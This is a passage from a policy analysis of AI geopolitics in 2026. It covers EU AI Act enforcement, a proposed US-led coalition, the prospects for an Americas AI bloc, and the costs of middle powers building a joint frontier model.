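The postponed duties fall heavily on European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers, stayed on schedule. The delay was therefore not a victory for Washington. The Commission has begun to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and on 29 August 2026 its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked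 developers about security and outside testing. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and which ones affected the EU, according to reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Britain's separate deal

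Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it ought to be the easiest European partner for the United States. The two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time.

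The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, the same month that Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration. American officials were reportedly frustrated by slow progress in wider trade talks, particularly over British food standards and the digital services tax, which Britain charges on the revenue of large technology companies. In 2026 the American list of trade barriers still included this tax and similar ones in Canada and the EU. Disputes over food or tax can therefore stall an AI agreement, and Europe would still have trade disputes with Washington even if it gave up the AI Act.

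Technical cooperation has held up better. For example, American and British government testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. But that cooperation didn't exempt Britain from the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The proposal at the G7 summit

Five days after that suspension began, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* summarizes what people familiar with the discussion told CNBC. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei suggested that its members cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on trade in chips and components that excludes China, and on countering the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark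 Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a looser international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. But Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that his colleague Chris Lehane said standards could be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". If countries had to accept the standards to get access, the forum would become a bloc. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, and urged the rich democracies to regulate it together.

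There is a good case for such a coalition. European countries would get models they can't build themselves, and governments could split the work of testing them. Shared standards would also make it harder for a developer to play one regulator off against another. The companies would benefit too, since a single set of rules is cheaper to follow and excluding China would remove some competitors. Their proposals may still be right, but this self-interest is a reason to check them carefully.

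Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer only if they and civil society help write the standards and compliance is mandatory. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force blacklists countries that fall far enough short of its standards, which makes it harder for their banks to do business abroad.

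This would be hard to copy for AI. The companies that most need supervision are mainly American, and a US-led body would have to enforce its standards against them. The other members could refuse to buy a model that failed the body's tests, but the United States could respond by withholding the next one. The lunch produced no commitments, and the administration that would lead the coalition had just shown it could withdraw access without consulting anyone.

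### What independence would cost Europe

The case for European sovereignty starts from that risk. If Washington can switch off a model or restrict a Dutch company's sales, European governments have good reason to want alternatives. The Commission's June package therefore included a revised Chips Act, with new priorities for chip design and AI chips, and a plan for European cloud and data-centre capacity (SEMI Europe, *EU Policy Brief*, 2026).

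The EU's most expensive AI project is its planned gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a fund of 20 billion euros for four or five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about 30 billion euros, according to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost 500 billion euros or more.

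The thirty billion euros of public and private money is roughly a tenth of what the big American cloud companies spent on infrastructure in 2025. If each site still gets 100,000 chips, the seven sites will have 700,000 in total. The United Arab Emirates could import that many in about 17 months under the preliminary understanding it reached with Washington in 2025.

Most of the gigafactories' chips would also have to come from American designers. The sites could therefore protect Europe against the loss of an American model or cloud service, but not against a chip embargo. Building a European chip industry that could withstand an embargo would take far longer than building a data centre.

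Still, some independence would improve Europe's bargaining position even if it wanted to join a US-led coalition, because its current alternatives to American models are weaker European ones or Chinese ones. The most likely transatlantic agreement is probably a narrow one. The EU would get more dependable access to chips and models in return for joint testing and closer export controls, and it would keep the AI Act. The agreement could fail if the US also demanded changes to the Act or imposed the export controls before the EU had agreed to them.

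The EU is hoping for help from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, expecting voters' anger at technology companies to make American politicians more receptive. But a Democratic Congress may be no easier to deal with on ASML, since Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democratic critic of the technology companies, supports the MATCH Act.

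## Could the Americas form an AI bloc of their own?

An AI bloc of the Americas would connect US chips and models to the minerals, electricity and markets of the rest of the hemisphere. It is the proposed grouping based most purely on geography. If location matters much, we should see countries in the Americas building closer AI ties with one another than with countries elsewhere. The United States, Mexico and Canada have done so to some extent, in hardware. Farther south, most of the important AI ties are between a single country and the United States or China.

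| Country | What it would mainly bring | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, models, most of the world's AI compute | founder | no |
| Canada | Researchers, hydropower | observer | no |
| Mexico | Server assembly | no | no |
| Brazil | Large market, renewable power, graphite, rare earths | no | signed July 2026 |
| Chile | Copper, lithium | signed June 2026 | no |
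| Argentina | Lithium, oil and gas | signed June 2026 | no |
| Panama | Canal and ports | signed June 2026 | no |
| Costa Rica, El Salvador | Factory sites near the US market | signed June 2026 | no |
| Paraguay | Hydropower | signed October 2026 | no |

Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica have also signed the WAICO agreement. No country in the Americas is known to belong to both groups, and many, including Colombia and Peru, seem to belong to neither.

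### Minerals and electricity

South America's copper and lithium would give an AI bloc less hold over chipmaking than gallium gives China. Chile is the world's largest producer of copper and the second-largest of lithium, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New Chilean govt signs agreement with US on critical minerals* (2026). Together with Argentina and Bolivia, it has more than half of the world's lithium resources. Data centres need both metals, but lithium goes mostly into batteries and copper into wiring. Brazil's rare earths are closer to a chokepoint, though the shortage there is of refineries rather than ore.

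China is also Chile's biggest customer for copper and lithium, so a bloc that refused to sell minerals to China would cost Chile far more than it would cost the United States.

Electricity may be the better offer. Ámbito's *América Latina quiere convertirse en la próxima frontera* reports that 85 percent of Brazil's electricity and 68 percent of Chile's comes from renewable sources. So far Latin America has used little of its power for computing. It has fewer than 600 data centres, with a total capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, less than Britain's. The campus the United Arab Emirates plans in Abu Dhabi would have more than three times Latin America's capacity.

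In one of the biggest investments under way, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is putting up to 39 billion dollars into data centres in north-eastern Brazil. It apparently chose the area partly because undersea cables run from there to Europe and Africa. Under the American rule of November 2026, suppliers would need a licence from the US Commerce Department to fill such a site with advanced American chips. Brazil's neighbours have no part in the project.

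### What North America already shares

Mexico's part in AI hardware is assembly. In October 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a very large plant in Guadalajara for Nvidia's "superchips", boards that combine AI chips with an ordinary processor, according to Mexico News Daily's *Trump’s chip tariff poses mixed fortunes for Mexico’s growing semiconductor industry*. The chips come from Taiwan. OECD's *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem* counts four main chip companies in Mexico, none of which makes chips from wafers. Intel does design work there, and the other three do later stages of manufacturing, such as packaging and testing.

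Mexico sold $466 million worth of chips to the United States in 2024, or 75 percent of its chip exports. These figures understate Mexico's role in AI because trade statistics count finished servers as computers rather than chips.

The USMCA, the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, gives this trade a legal basis. Its digital chapter bars the United States, Mexico and Canada from charging duties on software sent electronically, and generally from requiring companies to keep data on local computers. It also limits when a government can demand a program's source code, though regulators can ask for it in a specific investigation. Another clause lets two members end the agreement if the third signs a free-trade deal with a "non-market" country, which in practice means China. Pax Silica's declaration has no clause this strict. But the USMCA clause covers only trade agreements, so a member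 could join WAICO or buy Chinese AI without triggering it.

The USMCA hasn't kept tariffs at zero. *México ante la revisión del T-MEC* (2026), by the Mexican think tank IMCO, puts average US tariffs in 2025 at 3.7 percent on Mexican goods and 2.4 percent on Canadian ones, compared with 5.6 percent for the EU. IMCO wanted the three governments to use the agreement's 2026 review to coordinate on chips and critical minerals. Mexico News Daily's *US chip lobby urges tariff-free treatment for North American semiconductors under USMCA* reports that the American chip industry's lobby asked for no tariffs on North American chips and no weakening of the agreement's digital chapter. The tariff request suggests that chip companies' tariff-free access wasn't already secure.

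Mexico's government doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it has stayed out of Pax Silica. One likely reason is that signing would add little, since Mexico already has access to the American market through the USMCA. Another may be political. Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, which all had left-wing governments, stayed out of a security agreement that the United States signed with 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries in March 2026.

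Canada has more to contribute to the AI itself. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the early work on deep learning, and the country gets most of its electricity from hydropower. But its prime minister has been looking for partners outside the hemisphere.

### Why six Latin American countries signed

Five Latin American governments joined Pax Silica on 26 June 2026. Argentina's ambassador, Alec Oxenford, gave the most openly geographic reason. He said in La Nación's *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina* that companies were moving production closer to the United States, and that Argentina's main opportunity was to bring some of it to "our hemisphere". Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, mentioned lithium and the Vaca Muerta oil and gas field but avoided discussing specific projects. A draft resolution in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies later called on the government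 to hand over a complete copy of what it had signed.

El Salvador's ambassador, Milena Mayorga, spoke of cooperation on AI, innovation and secure supply chains, according to Swissinfo's *Argentina, El Salvador, Chile, Costa Rica y Panamá se unen*. Helberg gave the clearest stated reason for Costa Rica, stressing that both Central American countries are close enough to the United States to attract factories.

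Panama joined Pax Silica after strong American pressure. E-International Relations' *Between Pax Silica and WAICO* reports that Panama left the Belt and Road Initiative in February 2025, after the Trump administration vowed to retake the Panama Canal. In January 2026, Panama's Supreme Court annulled the legal basis for a Hong Kong company's concessions at two canal ports. Panama is now the test site for the American cargo-checking system, which would give approved shipments of chips and minerals a "Fast Lane" through customs. Faster customs would be one of Pax Silica's few members-only benefits, though the State Department plans to offer the system to other trusted partners if the pilot works.

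Chile's policy changed with its government. In February 2026, under the left-wing president Gabriel Boric, officials were considering whether to let China Mobile lay a $500 million cable from Valparaíso to Hong Kong. The United States revoked the visas of the transport minister and two other officials, accusing them of undermining regional security. *Untethering South America from US Cables After Rubio Pressures Chile in Trans-Pacific* (Heine and Ortiz Freuler, 2026) points out that Chilean law effectively required these officials to consider the application. The right-wing José Antonio Kast became president in March and, on his first full day in office, presided over the signing of a minerals declaration with the United States. It committed the two countries to hold consultations and explore ways to finance projects.

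In *Pax Silica*, the Chilean law professor Aránguiz doesn't think Chile should have stayed out, but warns that it could go on selling raw materials and buying back the technology made from them. Aránguiz adds that the declaration has so little substance that its real content will come from the funds, laws and exclusions the United States attaches to it later. Aránguiz thinks Chile is strong enough to help design these, but also needs an industrial policy to move beyond mining, for example into refining.

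Paraguay joined Pax Silica on 23 October. Its president, Santiago Peña, said Paraguayans had gone from consuming technology to producing it. Infobae noted that the State Department's announcement didn't name any investments or companies, or specify which minerals it meant. But ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026) reports that the American company Crusoe had already agreed to build its first Latin American data centre in Paraguay with a local partner, Araico.

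All six had also signed the March security agreement, which RANE's *U.S. and Allies Agree on Aggressive Approach Against Latin American Drug Trafficking* (2026) describes as an agreement among governments ideologically aligned with Trump. Peru, Ecuador and several others signed it without joining Pax Silica, so political closeness isn't enough to explain who joined. It still distinguishes the six from Brazil and Mexico better than location or resources do, though it could disappear at the next election.

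### Brazil's many partners

A hemispheric bloc without Brazil would lack Latin America's largest economy, worth about 2.6 trillion dollars a year. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil's public management minister, Esther Dweck, took part in the WAICO signing in July. But the Brazilian government says it doesn't want to depend on either Chinese or Western models. Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026) also quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva calling for AI governance in which every state has a seat, which is close to what China says WAICO offers.

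Brazil's other agreements fit that position. In April 2026 it agreed with the Chinese company iFlytek to develop language models for Brazilian Portuguese, along with translation and cybersecurity tools. Brasil 247's *Governo firma acordo com China para desenvolver inteligência artificial nacional* quotes the acting science minister, Luis Fernandes, warning that countries without their own capacity would depend on foreign technology and might have limited access to it. Two months later Brazil signed a digital partnership with the EU covering AI governance, chips and high-performance computing. The EU had such partnerships with only four other countries, according to Brasil 247's *Brasil e UE firmam parceria para cooperação em governança de inteligência artificial*. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that Brazil's proposed AI law resembles the EU's and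 interprets the whole pattern as a hedge.

Independence is still mostly a goal. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a professor at the Federal University of ABC, told Agência Brasil that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects, he would have to spend half of it on cloud storage from a company such as Amazon or Huawei.

Lula won re-election in October 2026 with 51.8 percent of the vote, after Trump imposed tariffs on Brazilian goods. CBN's *Lula is Declared Winner of Brazil's Election as Bolsonaro Rejects Results* quotes him telling supporters that Brazil would not accept "being anyone's backyard". His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, would probably have moved closer to Washington, so a swing of about two percentage points might have put most of South America's economy on the American side. Brazil is now likely to stay out of any US-led bloc until at least the end of Lula's term in 2030.

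### Latam-GPT

Latin American countries have a shared AI model, Latam-GPT. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched it on 10 February 2026 because most models are trained on relatively little material about the region. Gabriel Boric, Chile's president at the time, said, for example, that far more information is available on the siege of Calais than on the siege of Chillán, a battle in Chile's war of independence. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists some of the material the team has used to refine the model, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

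The Rio Times' *Chile Launches Latin America’s Own AI Model for $550,000* reports more than 30 participating institutions in eight countries. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) says Chile presented the model with 15 other countries. That higher count may include governments that support the project in other ways. The $550,000 came mainly from CENIA itself and CAF, a regional development bank.

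Latam-GPT depends heavily on American technology. It has 70 billion parameters and builds on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. CENIA developed the first version on Amazon's cloud, using more than eight terabytes of data. It planned to train later versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, at a cost of close to five million dollars, as Euronews (2026) reports. Even if all that money went on chips, it would buy fewer than 170 H100s at around 30,000 dollars each. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips.

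There is little public evidence yet of how well Latam-GPT performs. Alejandro Barros, an academic at the University of Chile, thinks it has no chance of competing with the large global models. But CENIA intends it mainly for local services, such as tools to help hospitals manage their resources, and offers it free to companies and public institutions that want to build them. A model trained on Peruvian records could be useful in Peru even if it's much weaker than the global models at programming.

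Latam-GPT is a weak start for a bloc, though, because anyone can use it, so countries gain almost nothing by being members. CENIA's other regional project, an index of AI readiness in 19 countries produced with ECLAC (2025), the UN's economic commission for the region, is also open to everyone. Both projects are good examples of regional cooperation without a bloc.

### Few ties between neighbours

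Every coastal country in South America has an undersea cable connection to the United States, which handles most of the region's international traffic, but no cable runs directly from South America to Asia. Heine and Ortiz Freuler compare the network to a wheel, with the United States at the hub. Trade, however, has shifted toward China, which overtook the United States as the region's largest trading partner in 2025.

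The minerals deals follow the same pattern as the cables. American officials described a Washington summit in February 2026 as an early step towards a trade bloc that would counter China's hold on minerals, according to LatinNews' *Argentina and Paraguay, among others, sign US critical minerals deals* (2026). But the governments that attended signed separate agreements with the United States. For example, Argentina and Chile could have offered their lithium jointly and demanded refineries in return. By negotiating separately, they made it easier for Washington to play one off against the other.

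Proximity is a weaker argument for a bloc than it might seem, since São Paulo is farther from Washington than Berlin is. Data takes 150 milliseconds to reach São Paulo from Northern Virginia but only two from a data centre in nearby Vinhedo, so companies that need quick responses have a reason to build in Brazil rather than use US sites. Delays matter much less for training models, but Latin America has to compete for that work with Canada, the Nordic countries, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Proximity matters more for heavy goods such as server racks, which helps Mexico but not Argentina.

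US pressure is the best reason to think a hemispheric bloc could form. The Trump administration has revived the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy of keeping outside powers out of the Americas, and its actions in Panama and Chile show that it will impose serious penalties. This pressure could eventually push Chinese companies out of much of the region's digital infrastructure. But Washington applies it to one country at a time, and Brazil's election suggests that it can also help politicians who resist. Neither the administration's 2025 security strategy nor its AI plan mentions an AI race in the hemisphere, according to E-International Relations. Pax Silica also includes countries outside the Americas, such as Japan and Norway.

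Electricity is one area where neighbours do depend on each other. Brazil and Paraguay jointly own the Itaipú dam, and Paraguay has long sold Brazil much of its half of the power. ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026) reports that Crusoe's data centre will use electricity from Itaipú and that Paraguay's state utility hasn't disclosed the terms. If more such projects follow, Paraguay will have less power to sell to Brazil, and its AI partnership with the United States will have weakened one of the few strong ties between South American neighbours.

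## Could middle powers build a bloc without the United States or China?

The likely members of a middle-power bloc, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Australia, are far apart, but they all depend on AI that a foreign government can cut off. At their current spending, they could probably maintain a useful model of their own that is somewhat behind the best ones. A joint frontier model would cost far more, and they would need American chips to train it.

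Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, put the idea on the political agenda at Davos in January 2026, when he urged middle powers to work together against pressure from larger ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes "variable geometry", or forming different coalitions for different issues, as a central part of his doctrine. On AI, he wanted countries to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Canada can't easily avoid that choice alone. Its government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre in Alberta.

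### The case for a joint model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) is the most developed plan. Its 29 contributors include several members of an Oxford research group and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. They argue that a country without a frontier model becomes dependent if it adopts American or Chinese systems, because the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best versions or cut it off. If it limits its use of those systems, its companies, scientists and armed forces fall behind. Seven months after the paper was published, the suspension of Anthropic's models showed how quickly access could be cut off.

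They compare four strategies:

| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months | Better, but some dependence remains | Low |
| Back a national company | Behind, because each country works separately | Partial, since the company may need foreign owners | High for each country |
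| Build a model together | At or near the frontier | Strong, through shared governance | Shared |

The comparison flatters the last strategy, because countries can already do the first three and nobody has tried the fourth.

Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative, and the Blueprint gives two main reasons not to rely on them. Their licences can restrict how governments use them. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses. Governments may also stop developers from publishing models that could help people make weapons, which would widen the gap between open and closed models.

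A joint project would pool compute, talent and data, and spread the fixed cost of training. Under one proposal, members would contribute money, chips or data to a few core facilities and receive access in return. Managers would be able to act without waiting for every government to agree, because long consensus processes have slowed other international projects.

### Working the numbers

In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in known large clusters, according to the Blueprint. That was about a third of China's 231,000 and a fourteenth of the United States' 1,079,000.

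The gap looks smaller in Epoch AI's newer and broader count. All countries other than the United States and China together have a quarter as much compute as the United States. But that figure includes the Gulf states and Southeast Asia, and American companies own some of the data centres counted. The gap is also growing, because the American share of new compute is rising.

The Blueprint projects hardware and training costs by extending past growth, at 2.4 times a year for the leading training run and 1.9 times for the leading cluster:

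| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

It compares this with more than 20 billion euros in EU commitments, largely for the planned gigafactories. That is about 23 billion dollars, enough to buy the leading cluster of 2028. But the original plan divided the money among four or five sites, so each would get between 4.6 and 5.8 billion dollars. That would buy roughly the leading cluster of 2026, but the Blueprint expected the sites to be ready in 2027, when the leading cluster would cost about twice as much. The later expansion to seven sites and 30 billion euros hardly changes the amount per site. Several sites can train one model together, though the authors accept that having the chips in one place still gives some advantage.

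These projections are probably too low for a country that wants to stay at the frontier. They give the cost of one training run or one cluster, and the Blueprint notes that a leading developer may pay for several in a year. Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, at least four times the Blueprint's figure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts total American capital spending above 700 billion dollars in 2026, while the Blueprint expected about 300 billion for 2025. The gigafactories' whole budget, which will take years to spend, is about 5 percent of that 2026 total.

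The authors don't think a coalition has to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and want the project to invest in new methods as well as larger clusters. But they also describe both companies' models as performing below the frontier, so these examples are good evidence that a coalition could follow closely but weak evidence that it could lead.

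Talent looks like a better asset. According to the Blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for California long ago, so it is closer to an upper limit on how many might come home. Members could also share the cost of expert-labeled training data, which is among the most expensive data to get. Some manufacturers might contribute private data in return for better access to the model.

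### A club with more modest aims

*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, proposes that the EU bring together countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, starting with cooperation that doesn't depend on one shared project. The members would run joint research programmes on new approaches, including AI for robots. The EU would open its AI gigafactories to the others in return for money and access to their computing facilities. The club would also offer its technology to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

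ECFR would leave regulation for later because most of these governments care more about innovation. Existing laws suggest this is realistic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions it studied were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to evaluate their models.

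Brookings accepts that no coalition can match American spending, but thinks middle powers can still preserve some choice by acting together. It suggests pooled procurement and modular sovereignty, which doesn't depend on owning everything. Health ministries that buy a system together, for example, could insist on the right to move their data to another supplier, which a small country might not manage alone. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths to pursuing independence.

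These proposals are much easier to start than a joint frontier model, and they would be useful even if the members never trained one. But they wouldn't replace an American model that the US government had withdrawn, at least for work that needs the best system available.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks people who talk about sovereign frontier AI rarely face what it would take. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the order against Anthropic, assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States is too unreliable to depend on. If both are true, Leicht argues, a country needs its own frontier model and has to build it with methods known to work, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

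In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, which researches careers and global problems, Leicht estimated the cost at about 500 billion dollars over four years, more than 14 times the gigafactories' budget. That is 125 billion dollars a year, or roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, so these economies could afford it if they treated it like defence. Leicht also compares it to defence, because nobody expects a warplane to recover its cost, but he doubts that any finance ministry would currently agree. He also expected each six-month delay to add at least 100 billion dollars, which would bring the total to about 600 billion by December.

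Besides money, the project would need 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, by Leicht's rough guess. That is more than four times as many as the EU plans for all its gigafactories. The American government could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. It could also deny the project's engineers the American coding agents that now do much of the work at leading labs. And it could retaliate, for example by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence with European governments.

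American pressure could also split the coalition. Leicht would ideally include Britain, Japan and South Korea, but thinks they have too much to lose in their relations with the United States, so he would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Even they might leave if the United States offered them data centres and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, he would require members to hand over most of the money and other resources at the start, with no way of getting them back. This would make leaving harder, but would probably also make governments more reluctant to join.

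Leicht isn't persuaded by the cheaper "fast follower" idea either. If the coalition develops everything itself but finishes four months late, it will spend almost as much as the leaders and never have the best model to sell. If it learns from the leaders' models, for example by distillation, it can spend less but needs to see what they are doing, and American developers could limit that by releasing fewer models and showing less of how they work. Publishing the follower's models would also be unsafe, because terrorists and hostile governments would get any dangerous new capability a few months after it appeared.

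Other sceptics doubt that the best model is worth so much. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what frontier developers can charge, so users keep most of the benefit. *The smart second mover*, also from Silicon Continent, recommends that Europe become a fast, skilled user of AI, much as Germany and the United States applied British technology in the nineteenth century. This strategy makes sense for most businesses, but less for cyber defence.

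### Bargaining for access

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries should instead treat frontier AI as an import and negotiate the terms. A country would offer an American developer a large data centre and ask in return for the same commercial access to the developer's models that American customers get. He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with governments, because governments can bring other disputes into a deal, as Washington did with Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal. A company that relied on computing power in Norway, for example, would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on Norwegians.

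The country would have to build quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Speed could be a problem for European countries where planning permission and grid connections take years.

These contracts might not protect a country when it most needs them. In the interview on 19 June, Leicht called the suspension of Fable a "red herring", because Americans had lost access too. A week later, Washington restored access to Mythos for a list of organisations, all of them American. Leicht had said that data centres alone wouldn't secure access to such restricted models, and that governments would also have to agree on security standards for the organisations using them. So his proposal does more to secure ordinary commercial access than access to the models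 that governments may want most.

He would support a frontier project if governments were willing to pay for it and these deals failed, for example because Washington blocked them or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres. Neither condition clearly holds yet. No group of governments has offered anything close to 500 billion dollars, and Fable came back worldwide in July.

A reply by guywj in *The Future's Not Set* suggests that middle powers first pool the chokepoints they already hold. Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment might together win better terms than any of them could separately. If that failed, the same coalition could then build a model. Pooling chokepoints would be much cheaper than building a model, and the hard part of both plans is keeping the members together. Leicht thinks Washington might not bother to stop a joint frontier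 project at first, because it would expect the project to fail. But Washington would pay much closer attention to a coalition that had just threatened America's chip supply.

### What governments have paid for

Canada and Germany have come closest to forming a bloc without the United States or China. They announced a digital alliance in December 2025, and on 14 February 2026 they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists computing infrastructure, research and training as priorities but gives no budget. The two countries have since added a partnership on chips (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains*, 2026).

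More money has gone to companies. Observer's *Aidan Gomez’s Cohere Acquires Germany’s Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026) reports that in April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha, with about 600 million dollars from the German retail company Schwarz Group. The two signed the merger agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval, according to Potter's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026). They plan systems that can run without an internet connection, for use by public authorities and in critical infrastructure, as *Neue KI-Allianz für Behörden und kritische Infrastruktur* explains.

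Canada's government followed in October by taking a stake in Cohere worth 1.6 billion dollars, presumably Canadian. The company promised to stay Canadian, and its funding round could reach 7 billion dollars, according to Potter's *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (2026). The promise matters because American companies have bought many ventures that grew out of Canadian research. *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) reports that by November, Canada and Germany had also announced investments in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit for developing AI that is safe by design.

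France's Mistral is Europe's other main contender. It raised 3 billion euros in September 2026 at a valuation of more than 21 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reports that Samsung led the round together with a fund backed by the European Commission. ASML led the previous round. Two companies important to the chip supply chain, one South Korean and one Dutch, have therefore invested in the same French developer without any treaty between their governments.

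Mistral expected its annual revenue rate to pass a billion dollars by the end of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*, but it is still small by American standards. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* describes a loan for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, less than half the number that the Emirati company G42 got permission to buy in 2025. Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* reports that a single Amazon campus serving Anthropic is designed for 2.2 gigawatts, eleven times as much. Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither Mistral nor Cohere has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California law.

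None of this is a joint training project. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, but its purpose is to fund research breakthroughs and attract leading researchers. Latam-GPT is a shared model, though it builds on one from Meta. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June event where an adviser complained that little had followed Carney's speech. That is less true now, but governments have mostly backed national companies, a strategy the Blueprint considers inadequate. They have found it easier to agree on joint statements. In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU called for controls on frontier models, though Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain was not among them.

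### What could a coalition reach?

Middle powers can't build a frontier model on their current budgets. The Blueprint makes a good case that they have the people and the wealth, but the money they have committed is closer to the price of one cluster than of a frontier programme. They would also need the United States to keep allowing chip exports to a project meant to reduce their dependence on it. New methods could change this, though American and Chinese developers would copy any that became known.

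A bloc that follows the frontier is much more realistic than one that leads it. Mistral's and Cohere's latest funding rounds could together bring in around $10 billion, roughly what the Blueprint projects the leading cluster of 2027 will cost. The two companies won't spend it all on chips, and they compete for many of the same customers. Their money would go further if they shared the most expensive stage of training and then built separate products on the result. The Blueprint proposes pooling this stage, but neither company appears to have agreed to it.

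A middle-power bloc behind the frontier would have to compete with free Chinese models that may well be better. Its advantage would be legal authority over the companies that own its models, which the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues is the real chokepoint in frontier AI. The US government can't order a French company to switch off its model, although it could stop the company from getting more chips. For that reason, a defence ministry that won't use a Chinese model might reasonably accept a weaker European model over an American one.

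A European model would also help such a ministry bargain for access to an American one. To use invented numbers, if guaranteed access to the American model is worth 100 to the ministry and its best acceptable alternative is worth 20, it would accept conditions with a burden of up to 80. A European model worth 60 would lower that limit to 40, even if the ministry kept using the American one. It would not change the bargaining position of an ordinary company that is happy with a Chinese model worth 70.

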